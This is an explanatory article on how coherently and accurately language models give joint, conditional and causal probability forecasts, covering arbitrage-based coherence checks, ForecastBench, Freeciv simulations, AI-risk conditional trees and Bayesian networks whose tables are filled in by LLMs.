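Filbry and colleagues counted every deviation as a violation, however small, so their violation rates can't be compared with the arbitrage profits. They also sampled the answers with some randomness, so some violations may be noise. The Taiwan answers, which add up to 123%, are harder to dismiss as small or random deviations.

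They conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that lasts across conversations. Another possible explanation is that asking the questions in a single chat makes the test too easy. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a model that sees all the options together can make its answers coherent "via simple arithmetic". After answering 35%, Gemini only has to subtract from 100 to get a coherent second answer. If it did that with the Taiwan questions, it would put the chance of a blockade at 35% in a chat that began with the first question and at 12% in a chat that began with the second. Each chat would be coherent, but the forecast would depend on which question came first.

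### Ten checks on ordinary forecasting questions

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten specific rules on questions about politics, economics and other news before Andrews and Sarkar's study. Like Andrews and Sarkar's study, it measured incoherence by the profit a gambler could guarantee, but here the gambler trades with a logarithmic market maker whose starting prices are the model's answers.

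Suppose the model gives an event probability r and its opposite s. The gambler moves the two prices to p and 1 − p. With the constant b set at one dollar, the profit is 2 ln p − ln(r(1 − s)) if the event happens and 2 ln(1 − p) − ln((1 − r)s) if it does not. The guaranteed profit is largest when these are equal, which gives

$$-2\ln\!\Big(\sqrt{r(1-s)}+\sqrt{(1-r)s}\Big).$$

The logarithmic version is 0.010 for answers of 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.057 for answers of 0.89 and 0.01. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 for both pairs, because both sums differ from 1 by 0.1. The logarithmic version gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1, where a few percentage points can change the odds many times over.

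The table covers five of the ten checks. A failure is a profit of at least 0.01. Each cell gives the result for questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, then the result for questions generated from news articles. The correlations are between a forecaster's average violation and its average Brier score. o1-mini is an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

| Check | What coherence requires | o1-mini's failure rate | Correlation with Brier score |
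|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| And | The chance of both events is within the Fréchet bounds | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(both) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Two conditionals | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(all three) | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |

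The conditional checks predicted accuracy best, perhaps because they are harder to pass by hedging. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and "and" checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. Averaged over all ten checks, arbitrage profits had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 with the Brier score, compared with 0.55 and 0.38 for the models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that doesn't test forecasting. Coherence was therefore only a slightly better guide to forecasting accuracy than MMLU scores.

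### Coherent answers can still be wrong

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Forecasts A and B for the three states are also both coherent, though at most one can be right. A model could pass the two-stock test by treating the stocks as independent, even if they usually rise and fall together. The test can catch answers that no joint distribution fits, but it can't show whether a coherent forecast links the stocks correctly.

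Coherence is especially easy for a model that gives extreme answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared ways of measuring a model's confidence on factual questions that take two steps to answer. The model should be at least as confident about the second step, given the answer to the first, as about the whole question. When it stated its confidence in words, it broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, mostly because it was nearly certain of everything. When the researchers instead measured confidence by how often 16 answers to each question agreed, the model broke the rule 31% of the time.

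A violation can come from incoherent beliefs or from a poor way of measuring them. If the true agreement rate is 80%, an estimate from 16 answers has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so some of the 31% is probably sampling error. Andrews and Sarkar avoid the question of whether beliefs or measurement are at fault by treating coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to any underlying belief.

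### One column for every outcome

The table M in the linear program has one column for every complete outcome. Four days of returns for one stock give 4⁴ = 256 columns, but ten days for two stocks would give 4²⁰, or about a trillion.

Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, studied the general problem of deciding whether the probabilities assigned to logical statements are consistent. The problem is NP-complete, meaning a proposed solution can be checked quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

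The solution is easy to check because it can be short. According to *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022), a theorem of Carathéodory guarantees that if K stated probabilities are consistent, some joint distribution over at most K + 1 outcomes matches them. If a forecaster gives the chance of winning each of fifty states and each of the 1,225 pairs of states, 1,276 maps suffice, but finding them among all the possible maps may be very hard. The problem is at least as hard as logical satisfiability, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, because it becomes satisfiability when all the probabilities are set to 1.

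*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) describes column generation, which avoids writing out the whole table. In terms of bets, the program starts with a few outcomes and finds the best bets against those alone. It then searches for an outcome in which these bets do worse, adds it to the table and solves again. If the guaranteed profit falls to zero, the forecast is coherent. If a profit remains and no worse outcome exists, the bets are a true Dutch book. Each search can be hard, but the table may stay small. *Column Generation Methods for Probabilistic Logic* extends the approach to finding the smallest changes that make inconsistent probabilities consistent.

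Checking only small groups of statements, as Paleka and colleagues do, takes less computation. Dragonevskiy notes that if the group size is fixed, the work grows only polynomially with the number of statements. But every small group can be consistent even when the whole set is not. Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 0.5 chance of winning each of three states and no chance of winning any two of them. The forecasts for any two states are consistent, because the party could always win exactly one of the two. Across all three states, the party can still win at most one, so its chances can't add up to more than 1, but they add up to 1.5.

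### Training models to be coherent

Andrews and Sarkar suggest training methods that encourage models to work through related events before answering, since GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all the questions together. A developer could reward a model for its answers to a group of questions and use the linear program to compute the reward exactly, without waiting for outcomes. Andrews had proposed using the arbitrage profit as a training penalty, but stressed that coherence alone is not enough as a goal.

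Correcting a model's answers afterwards has had limited success. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusts its forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the system enforced, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other rules or their accuracy.

Training on outcomes alone can also improve coherence, though unevenly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training an eight-billion-parameter model to forecast news events reduced arbitrage profits on Paleka and colleagues' checks by 15%. Violations of the "and" rule fell by 75%, but violations of the negation rule rose by 46%.

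Dragonevskiy trained a small model against a gambler who always found the best simple Dutch book. The model's answers became far more coherent, but two of the four training runs lost accuracy. Some answers collapsed to 50% for everything, and others became extreme and consistent but unrelated to the truth. After a Brier penalty on facts with known answers was added, eight of ten new runs avoided these failures, and the trained models were about as accurate as models trained without the gambler. The questions were templates about topics such as capital cities and mountain heights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work for forecasts of linked events.

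## Paired, conditional and branching questions

Testing whether a forecaster links events correctly requires knowing what happened, unlike testing coherence. The smallest such test uses two events, A and B. The forecaster can give either the probabilities of the four combinations or the probabilities of A, of B if A happens, and of B if A does not happen. The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that measures the accuracy of human and AI forecasters, has tried both formats and has also studied trees, which string several conditions together.

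### Five hundred pairs

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the institute's main benchmark, which gave AI models 1,000 questions about future events every two weeks. Half were ordinary yes/no questions, either taken from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket ("market" questions) or generated from public data such as stock prices and protest counts ("dataset" questions). The other half each combined two of these questions and asked for the probability that both events would happen, only the first would, only the second would, and neither would. Dataset questions had eight resolution dates, from a week to ten years away, so one pair of them required 32 probabilities. A full round required 11,250 probabilities, 9,000 of them for pairs.

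The benchmark used the Brier score. For comparison, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) answered 200 of the single questions. They answered no pairs, because expert time was expensive. Karger and colleagues filled in each group's forecasts for the pairs by multiplying its probabilities for the two single questions, which treats the events as independent.

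| Forecaster | Brier score, single questions | Brier score with pairs included |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 | 0.076 |
| General public | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| Best AI model | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.130 (GPT-4o) |

The human scores improved mostly for arithmetical reasons. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. Multiplying the answers to two questions gives 25% for each of the four combinations of outcomes, which lowers the average score to 0.19 even though the forecaster knows nothing more. A model that answered 50% to each combination would still get 0.25, and its answers would add up to 200%.

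Karger and colleagues conclude that the models were significantly worse at pairs, but the comparison does not show that they misjudged the links between events, because the human forecasts ignored those links. The models had also answered both halves of every pair, so they could have multiplied those answers too. Adding the pairs lowered both human scores by about a fifth. GPT-4o's best score on single questions was 0.133, and the same proportional drop would have brought it to about 0.11, but it scored 0.130 with the pairs included. The models' answers on pairs were therefore probably worse than the products of their separate answers.

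Ignoring a real link would have worsened the Brier score by much less than the 0.054 gap between superforecasters and GPT-4o. For two of the three states in the earlier example, if forecast B (with the shared national mood) is true, then forecast A, which treats the states as independent, is off by 0.09 on each of the four combinations. Its expected Brier score is therefore worse by 0.09², or 0.008. Many of the benchmark's pairs also had little or no link, because the two questions came from the same source but could be about unrelated topics. Random blocks of inputs in high dimensions have the same weakness.

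Until a market question resolved, the benchmark scored forecasts against the latest crowd forecast on the site. Scoring a pair of open questions against the product of their crowd forecasts would reward any model that assumed the two questions were independent.

By October 2025, the benchmark no longer included pairs. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger), published that month, described a redesign with 500 yes/no questions per round, each about a single event, but did not explain what had happened to the pairs. The institute's plans for autumn 2026 included questions about ranges of numbers but not pairs.

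### What parity with top forecasters covers

AI systems have since caught up on single questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, combined several language models with searches for recent news. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

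The superforecasters had last answered in 2024, so they and the new systems had no questions in common. The institute adjusts each score for question difficulty and links the two groups through older models that share questions with both. This method becomes less reliable over time.

Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The professionals led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The four best individual forecasters in the summer of 2026 were still human.

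Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the question, has been the main critic of the parity claim. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the benchmark has only yes/no questions and that the superforecasters worked under time pressure and not in teams. After the July announcement, its *Not So Fast* added that the institute had not addressed the copying of market prices. Bastani and colleagues had found that when GPT-4.5 saw a market's forecast, its answers had a 0.994 correlation with that forecast. Copying works on single questions because they often have a good market price. Prices for one event given another are much rarer, so a system that relies on copying could match superforecasters on single questions and still do badly on conditional ones.

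### If A happens, or if someone makes A happen

There is some evidence of such a gap. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander described conversations with people at the institute and reported that AI models it had tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand what the conditional questions meant. Alexander gives no scores and names no models, so it is hard to say how large the gap was or whether current models still have it.

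The researchers expected AI to improve gradually rather than suddenly. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. A new benchmark was due to give a better measure within a few months.

Companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a service that forecasts an outcome with and without a condition in a single run, to keep the two forecasts coherent with each other. But any two such probabilities are coherent by themselves. The restriction comes from the unconditional forecast,

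$$P(B) = P(A)\,P(B\mid A) + P(\text{not }A)\,P(B\mid \text{not }A),$$

which has to lie between them. If a system gives B a 30% chance overall, it can't give B 35% if A happens and 50% if it does not.

Users often want to know whether one event would cause another, but a conditional probability measures how often the two go together. Someone deciding how to vote might ask, "If the Democrats win the 2026 midterms, how likely is a bad economy in 2027?" to find out whether a Democratic win would cause a bad economy. Alexander points out that a bad economy in 2025 could both help the Democrats win and last into 2027.

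Suppose the election has no effect on the economy, and the probabilities are as follows.

| Economy in 2025 | Probability | Democrats win in 2026 | Bad economy in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The probability that Democrats win is 0.6, and the probability that they win and a bad economy follows is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32. The chance of a bad economy is therefore 0.32/0.6, or 53%, given a Democratic win, and 32.5% given a Republican win. These are the correct answers to the conditional questions, but the causal answer is 45% whoever wins.

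Researchers write the causal version as P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone sets X from outside. If z stands for everything that influences both X and Y, then

$$P(Y\mid \text{do}(X)) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(Y\mid X, z).$$

In the example, z is the economy in 2025, and the sum is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45.

The institute's researchers suggested to Alexander that an AI system could estimate causal effects in this way by forecasting every combination of the relevant variables. Ten yes/no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human to forecast but feasible for a machine. The method fails if the list of variables leaves out an important common cause. It can also fail if the list includes a consequence of the election, such as a new tax law, because holding the law fixed removes part of the election's effect. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something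 similar, but of no studies of how well it works.

Nobody can check such an estimate against the real world in the usual way, because we never see what would have happened if the election had gone the other way. But a conditional forecast can be scored if its condition comes true.

### Replaying a saved game

A computer game can supply the missing histories. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which several computer-controlled civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. The forecaster reads a report on the first 60 turns and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The program then continues the game and scores the answers.

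For a causal question, the program copies the saved game at turn 60 and changes one thing. In pilot tests, it either made one civilization a republic or gave it 500 extra gold. It then played the altered game, and the researchers scored forecasts that took the change into account. For a conditional question, the tester would instead collect many unaltered games and look at those in which the civilization became a republic by itself. Such civilizations may already be ahead of their rivals, because they first have to discover the necessary technology. Lee and colleagues had not yet released questions of this kind.

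For nine models, the researchers compared each model's original forecast with the one it made after learning of the change, scoring both against the altered game. Knowing about the change improved every model's average score, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. This test is easy to pass, since a model needs little causal insight to raise its forecast of a treasury that has just received 500 gold.

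In a control test with Claude Opus 4.5, adding a condition that changed nothing barely affected the model's Brier score, at 0.165 compared with 0.169. With the real change to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. The conditional wording therefore didn't cause the worse score. But the test doesn't show whether the model misjudged the effect of becoming a republic or whether the altered games were harder to predict.

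Even the ordinary questions were difficult. The average Brier score of the nine models rose from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.264 at turn 270, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. They answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so they had no trouble reading the reports. The 4,655 yes/no questions came from only eleven games, and one lost war can decide dozens of them, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,655 unrelated questions would. There is also no useful human comparison yet. Ten people tried 24 questions about quantities, and their average forecast was no better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

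So far each game, altered or not, has provided one outcome per question, so the difference between an altered game and the original reflects luck as well as the effect of the change. Lee and colleagues propose replaying the same saved game many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often each event happens. Alexander describes observing the full range of outcomes this way as a main attraction of the institute's Freeciv work.

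Drawing many outcomes from one saved game would make it much easier to tell which of two forecasters is better. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.3, and one forecaster says 0.3 while another says 0.4. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by 0.01, but the difference on a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.09. It takes about 340 outcomes for the expected lead to be twice the standard deviation of the average difference. In the real world those outcomes would have to come from about 340 different questions, whereas one saved game can provide them all.

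Replays would also show how often several events happen together, so a tester could compare a joint forecast with thousands of complete outcomes from one starting point. The results might not carry over to politics or economics, since Freeciv has fixed rules and its computer players don't adapt as people do. Across 30 models, scores on Freeciv and on the original ForecastBench had a rank correlation of only 0.43.

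### Trees of warning signs

Some outcomes are too distant for any of these tests. The institute's *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) instead examines which earlier events would reveal most about whether AI will cause human extinction before 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the population below 5,000.

The researchers held interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters who were more sceptical. The interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then usually named a series of increasingly strong warning signs for three dates, by default 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each sign had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, though this could be conditional on the previous sign. The interviewee then gave a new probability of extinction if the sign appeared. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone who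 supplied one of the most valuable questions.

The institute's staff turned the ideas into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the answer. One was whether AI developers would have to spend over $5 million to disable or destroy a power-seeking AI by 2050. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or did not happen.

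The study ranked questions by value of information, which is the amount by which the answer should change a forecaster's mind on average. There are several formulas. One based on the log score starts with the entropy of the forecast for extinction, U, and subtracts the average entropy after learning the answer to question C:

$$H(U) - P(C)\,H(U\mid C) - P(\text{not }C)\,H(U\mid \text{not }C).$$

Entropy is again the average of −ln p. Dividing by H(U) gives the share of the uncertainty that the question should remove.

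Suppose a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing, and the risk of extinction is 10% if it appears and 2% if it doesn't. The overall risk is 3.6%, and by this formula, asking about the sign removes 7.5% of the uncertainty about extinction. A one-in-a-thousand event that raised the risk from about 3.6% to 50% would be far more alarming, but asking about it would remove only 0.6%.

McCaslin and colleagues used a similar percentage to score 13 of the new questions and ten popular questions about AI from forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The highest score was 6.3%, for a question on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, while the highest score for a popular question was 0.28%.

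The popular questions were an easy baseline to beat, because nobody had chosen them to be informative about extinction. The measure also depends entirely on how forecasters expect to change their minds. If they are wrong about what a warning sign means, a useless question can score highly. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they predicted, but that would not show whether the changes were justified.

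The published trees are not joint forecasts of all their events, because most of the questions are about how one sign affects the risk of extinction, not how the signs affect each other. If two signs each double the risk, seeing both might quadruple it or might still only double it. For some of the diagrams, the institute multiplied the experts' average extinction probability of 17% by the average factor for each sign, because different experts had answered different questions. The resulting numbers may not match any single expert's beliefs.

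Interviews, question writing and eight people's forecasts took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models could do part of it. Models could supply the probabilities with less human work, but choosing the branches may be harder for them. When Good Judgment tested frontier models, it found that they wrote questions with ambiguous rules or questions that relied on data nobody collects.

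### Grading only the path that occurred

A tree of yes/no events doubles in width at every level. A tree of three events has one question about the first event, two about the second and four about the third, for a total of seven. A tree for fifty states is as unmanageable as a list of every possible combination of results. But only one path through the tree can occur, and the log score depends only on the probability assigned to that path.

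Suppose the three events on the path that occurred had branch probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their product is 0.04, and

$$\ln 0.04 = \ln 0.5 + \ln 0.4 + \ln 0.2$$

$$= -0.69 - 0.92 - 1.61 = -3.22.$$

So the score of the complete joint forecast is the sum of the scores of three answers. The tester doesn't need to ask for the other four because they don't affect the score, and fifty questions are enough to score a forecast for fifty states.

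This only works if the forecaster would have given the same answers before the outcome was known. Before an election, a developer could store a copy of a model along with its prompts, its news sources and an ordered list of states. After the election, a tester could ask the stored model for a party's chance in the first state, then for its chance in the second given the actual result in the first, and so on. Each question reveals only the results that the answer is meant to depend on. The tester must not choose the states or their order after seeing the results, because a list of surprising states would itself be a clue. The model must also have no access to later news, so a commercial model that its owner keeps updating would not qualify. People can't answer as if they didn't know the results, so they would have to fill in the whole tree before the election.

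Adding up Brier scores along the path also rewards honest answers, but the total depends on the order of the questions. Suppose event A has a 90% chance, and B has a 10% chance if A happens and a 90% chance if it does not. B's overall chance is then 18%, and A's chance given B is 50%. If both happen, the Brier scores total 0.82 when A comes first and 0.92 when B comes first. The log score is ln 0.09 = −2.41 in either order.

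Rare branches remain almost untested. In the three-event example, events lead to the third question only 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time. If p is the true distribution and r the forecast, the expected log score falls short of the best possible by

$$\sum_v p(v)\,D_v,$$

where p(v) is the chance of reaching question v, and D_v is the expected loss from a wrong answer there. If the true probability at the third question is 0.5 and the forecaster says 0.2, D_v is 0.22. The error costs only 0.045 per tree on average, because the question usually doesn't come up. At a branch that events reach one time in a thousand, the same error costs 0.0002. The log score of a full joint forecast has exactly the same blind spot, so the shortcut loses nothing, but it can't expose a model with absurd beliefs about, say, Alaska after a Trump win in New Jersey. The most important branches of the AI-risk trees may be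 just as rare.

In Freeciv, a tester could replay a saved game until enough runs reached the branch. A thousand runs would reach the third question about 200 times, but a one-in-a-thousand branch about once. Editing the saved game to force the unlikely event would be quicker, but it would test the causal forecast rather than the conditional one.

Language models also may not have a single joint forecast to grade. Any set of branch probabilities defines a coherent joint distribution, but asking about the events in another order can produce a different distribution, as Wu and Xiao found with Jev. Suppose a model gives A a 50% chance and B a 40% chance given A, so the probability of both is 20%. Asked about B first, it gives B a 30% chance and A a 50% chance given B, so the probability of both is 15%. If both events happen, the log score is −1.61 in the first order and −1.90 in the second, so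 a tester who picked the order afterwards could make the model look better or worse.

Fixing the order in advance prevents this. The natural order for events spread over time is chronological, but fifty states on one night have no natural order. In that case, the tester could choose several orders beforehand, ask for the path in each, and average the resulting probabilities before taking the logarithm. Here the average is 0.175, which gives a log score of −1.74, slightly better than −1.75, the average of the two separate scores. This method grades a single joint forecast, the average of the forecasts the model gives in different orders.

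Using a tree takes many more questions than grading it. The chance that a party wins a majority depends on a huge number of paths, so in practice someone would have to sample them. For each path, they would ask for the first probability, draw a result at random with that probability, ask for the next probability given that result, and continue to the last state. Ten thousand simulated maps of fifty states would take up to 500,000 questions.

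## Language models that fill in a graph of linked events

A Bayesian network records a joint forecast as a graph of which events depend on which, with a small table of probabilities for each event. A forecaster who samples election maps from a tree has to estimate a candidate's chance of winning Ohio again for every path of earlier state results, although most of the estimates would be almost the same. If the other states' results matter for Ohio only because they reveal the national mood, the forecaster can use a network that links Ohio to the mood and estimate the chance just twice, once for a mood that favors the candidate and once for a mood that doesn't.

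### From fifty states to 101 numbers

In the graph, arrows run to each event from the events it directly depends on, which are its parents. The arrows must never form a loop. Each event's table has one row for every combination of its parents' outcomes, and the row gives the event's probability in that case. If pa_i stands for the outcomes of event i's parents, the probability of a complete outcome is the product of one entry from each table:

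$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i\mid \text{pa}_i).$$

The missing arrows represent the assumption that once you know how an event's parents turned out, you can learn more about it only from events downstream of it in the graph.

Forecast B is a Bayesian network with an arrow from the national mood to each state. For fifty states it needs one number for the mood and two for each state, or 101 in total, compared with about 10¹⁵ for a full list of maps. Each state can have its own two numbers, so a safe state and a swing state can react differently to the same mood. The network stays small only if each event has few parents. An event with ten yes/no parents needs a table with 1,024 rows, and if every state depended on all the states before it in a list, the network would be as large as the full tree.

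A program can generate a map by choosing a mood at random and then drawing each state's result from the matching row, so it can generate ten thousand maps without asking the AI anything more. The tree method requires the tester to preserve a copy of the model, but here the forecaster can publish the tables before the election instead.

### A separate score for each table

As with a path through a tree, the log score of a network has one term per event:

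$$\ln P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i\mid \text{pa}_i).$$

Suppose the "mood" in forecast B is whether the party wins the national popular vote, which everyone can observe. The party wins it and carries two of the three states. The score is ln 0.5 + ln 0.9 + ln 0.9 + ln 0.1, or −0.69 − 0.11 − 0.11 − 2.30 = −3.21, and most of the loss comes from the third state's table. A correct 90% forecast still misses one time in ten and loses 0.33 on average, so one upset is weak evidence against it. If the table's average loss stays well above 0.33 over many elections, the forecaster knows that its 90% needs fixing.

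The expected loss from wrong tables splits up in the same way. If p is the true distribution, and D_iu is the expected loss from a wrong entry in row u of event i's table, the total is

$$\sum_i\sum_u p(u)\,D_{iu},$$

where p(u) is the chance that the parents turn out as row u describes.

The score splits this way only if someone observes every event in the graph. If the mood is only a modelling device, the probability of a map is an average over good and bad moods, and the logarithm of an average does not separate into terms. With one hidden mood, the total score is still easy to compute, but nobody can trace the loss to a single table. With k hidden yes/no causes, the average can have 2ᵏ terms. A forecaster who wants to trace errors should therefore define common causes by something measurable, such as the popular vote.

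### Eighty published networks

Filling in the probability tables is the main bottleneck in building Bayesian networks, according to *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026). Data are often scarce, and experts' time is expensive. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025), Nafar, Venable and colleagues tested whether language models could fill in these tables. They used eighty networks of at most fifty events each, taken from academic papers in fields from healthcare to finance. They gave the models each network's graph and a description of every event, and asked them to estimate the probabilities in the published tables.

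The researchers asked the model either for the probability of each possible state of an event in a separate query, rescaling the answers to add up to 1, or for the probabilities of all the states at once. Separate queries worked better for seven of the eight models. Nafar and colleagues suggest that when a model gives the probabilities together, the first ones it writes can bias the later ones. Andrews and Sarkar had found that asking about all the events together made a model's answers about stocks almost perfectly coherent, so the most coherent way of asking isn't always the most accurate.

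Each network's score was its expected loss in log score compared with the published network. The strongest simple baseline gave every state of an event the same probability. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other models without extended reasoning beat this baseline with both ways of asking. The larger reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts.

The researchers also tried token probabilities, meaning the chance that the model would write each state's name as its next word. These did worse than random numbers, possibly in part because of the scoring. A state missing from the twenty most likely continuations got a probability of zero, which the researchers replaced with about 10⁻⁸. For a yes/no event with a true chance of 10%, answering 10⁻⁸ lowers the expected log score by about 1.5 relative to answering 10%, while answering 50% lowers it by 0.37.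 But the choice of method clearly matters. As *Beyond Calibration* (2026) puts it, a language model has no single probability for an answer, because its token probabilities and its stated ones can disagree.

The correct answers in this test were simply the published tables. The collection includes tables based on data, tables based on expert opinion and some invented for demonstrations. The models may also have seen the networks in training. None of the questions was about a future event. Assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes is also an easy baseline to beat.

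### Three cases and a prior

A model's estimates may be more useful as a starting point for data. Let q_i be the model's probability for state i in some row, and c_i the number of times that state occurs in the data. Nafar and colleagues combined them with

$$p_i=\frac{\alpha q_i+c_i}{\alpha+\sum_j c_j},$$

which treats the model's answer as α imaginary observations. If the model says 20% and α is 10, its answer counts as two cases of "yes" and eight of "no". Three real cases of "yes" out of five then raise the estimate to 5/15, or 33%.

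In the main test, the researchers gave the model far less weight, setting α to 1 divided by the number of sampled cases. With ten cases, the model's answer counted as a tenth of an observation, so it mattered mostly in rows that no case matched. It still beat a prior of equal probabilities at every sample size. Three cases combined with GPT-4o's estimates gave a better network than thirty cases alone or GPT-4o alone. The estimates helped even with 1,000 cases, because unusual combinations of parent values rarely appear in a sample of that size. With 10,000 cases, simple counting was best.

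Nafar and colleagues then used networks to classify cases in nine real data sets, including one on *Titanic* passengers. With ten training cases, GPT-4o's estimates raised the average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy; 1 is best) from 0.63 to 0.70 on one kind of graph and from 0.69 to 0.72 on a simpler kind. With all the data, the gains were no longer statistically significant. But the first kind of graph came from the full training data, so its ten-case result partly depended on data that someone with only ten cases wouldn't have.

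### Factors behind a single answer

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, had the language model choose the events in the graph too. One of their examples is whether to build a charging station at a given location. The model first describes situations that would favour each answer and condenses them into factors, such as how easy the place is to reach. It then sees 128 random combinations of factor values and describes the chance of building in one of seven phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A program converts the phrases into numbers and looks for one probability p_j per factor value that reproduces them through the formula

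$$P(\text{build}\mid \text{factors})=\frac{\prod_j p_j}{\prod_j p_j+\prod_j(1-p_j)}.$$

For a new location, the model decides which factor values the description implies, and the program averages over the rest.

The formula is correct if both answers start at 50% and the factors are independent once the answer is known. Two factors that would each give 75% alone then combine to give 90%. If the two factors are the same fact in different words, the right probability is still 75%. Fitting the numbers to the model's judgments about whole combinations can correct some of this double counting. *ANCHOR* (2026) addresses it more directly by adding hidden events to the graph to represent what related factors have in common.

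There were no true probabilities to compare with, so Feng and colleagues used human judgments. For 350 pairs of conditions that supported the same answer, people said which condition supported it more strongly, or that the two were equal. *BIRD* reached an F1 score of 0.59. GPT-4 scored only 0.29 when it gave a probability for each condition separately, less than the 0.33 expected from guessing. But it scored 0.54 when it was given both conditions and picked one. Much of its trouble was therefore in putting separate judgments on a common scale. The test measures only whether the probabilities are in the right order, so a system whose probabilities were all too extreme could still get a perfect score.

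### Evidence one item at a time

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method similar to *BIRD*'s on future events, which *BIRD* did not do. The method starts with news and other evidence that an AI agent has already collected. The language model looks at one item at a time and judges how strongly it supports or opposes each possible answer, instead of reading everything together and giving a forecast. A fixed table turns these judgments into likelihoods, the probabilities of seeing the evidence if a given answer is true. A program then multiplies a prior by these likelihoods, following Bayes' rule.

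Multiplying likelihoods assumes the items are independent once the answer is known. In some of the questions, strong support means a likelihood of 0.85 if an option is true and 0.15 if it is false. One such item moves an even chance to 85%, and two move it to 97%. If both items are news stories about the same poll, the second should not change the probability. *LEAP* therefore asks the model to name each item's underlying source and keeps only one item per source.

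The test had 347 questions. The 157 forecasting questions came from the FutureX benchmark and had real outcomes. For these, the researchers allowed only evidence from before each question's cutoff date. The other 190 questions came from research and web-browsing benchmarks and had fixed answers. Across all the questions, *LEAP* improved accuracy for all five language models tested. It clearly improved the Brier score for three of them and left it about the same for the other two.

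The table shows which parts of the method mattered, based on sixty questions all answered with GPT-5.4-mini. The last column gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer was right.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with all the evidence | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| One prompt with *LEAP*'s prior, average of two answers | 0.250 | 0.147 |
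| *LEAP* | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| *LEAP* without removal of shared sources | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| *LEAP* without the prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |

The method in the second row uses about as much computing as *LEAP*, so extra computing doesn't explain the improvement. Ignoring shared sources removed more than a third of the gain in Brier score and most of the gain in calibration.

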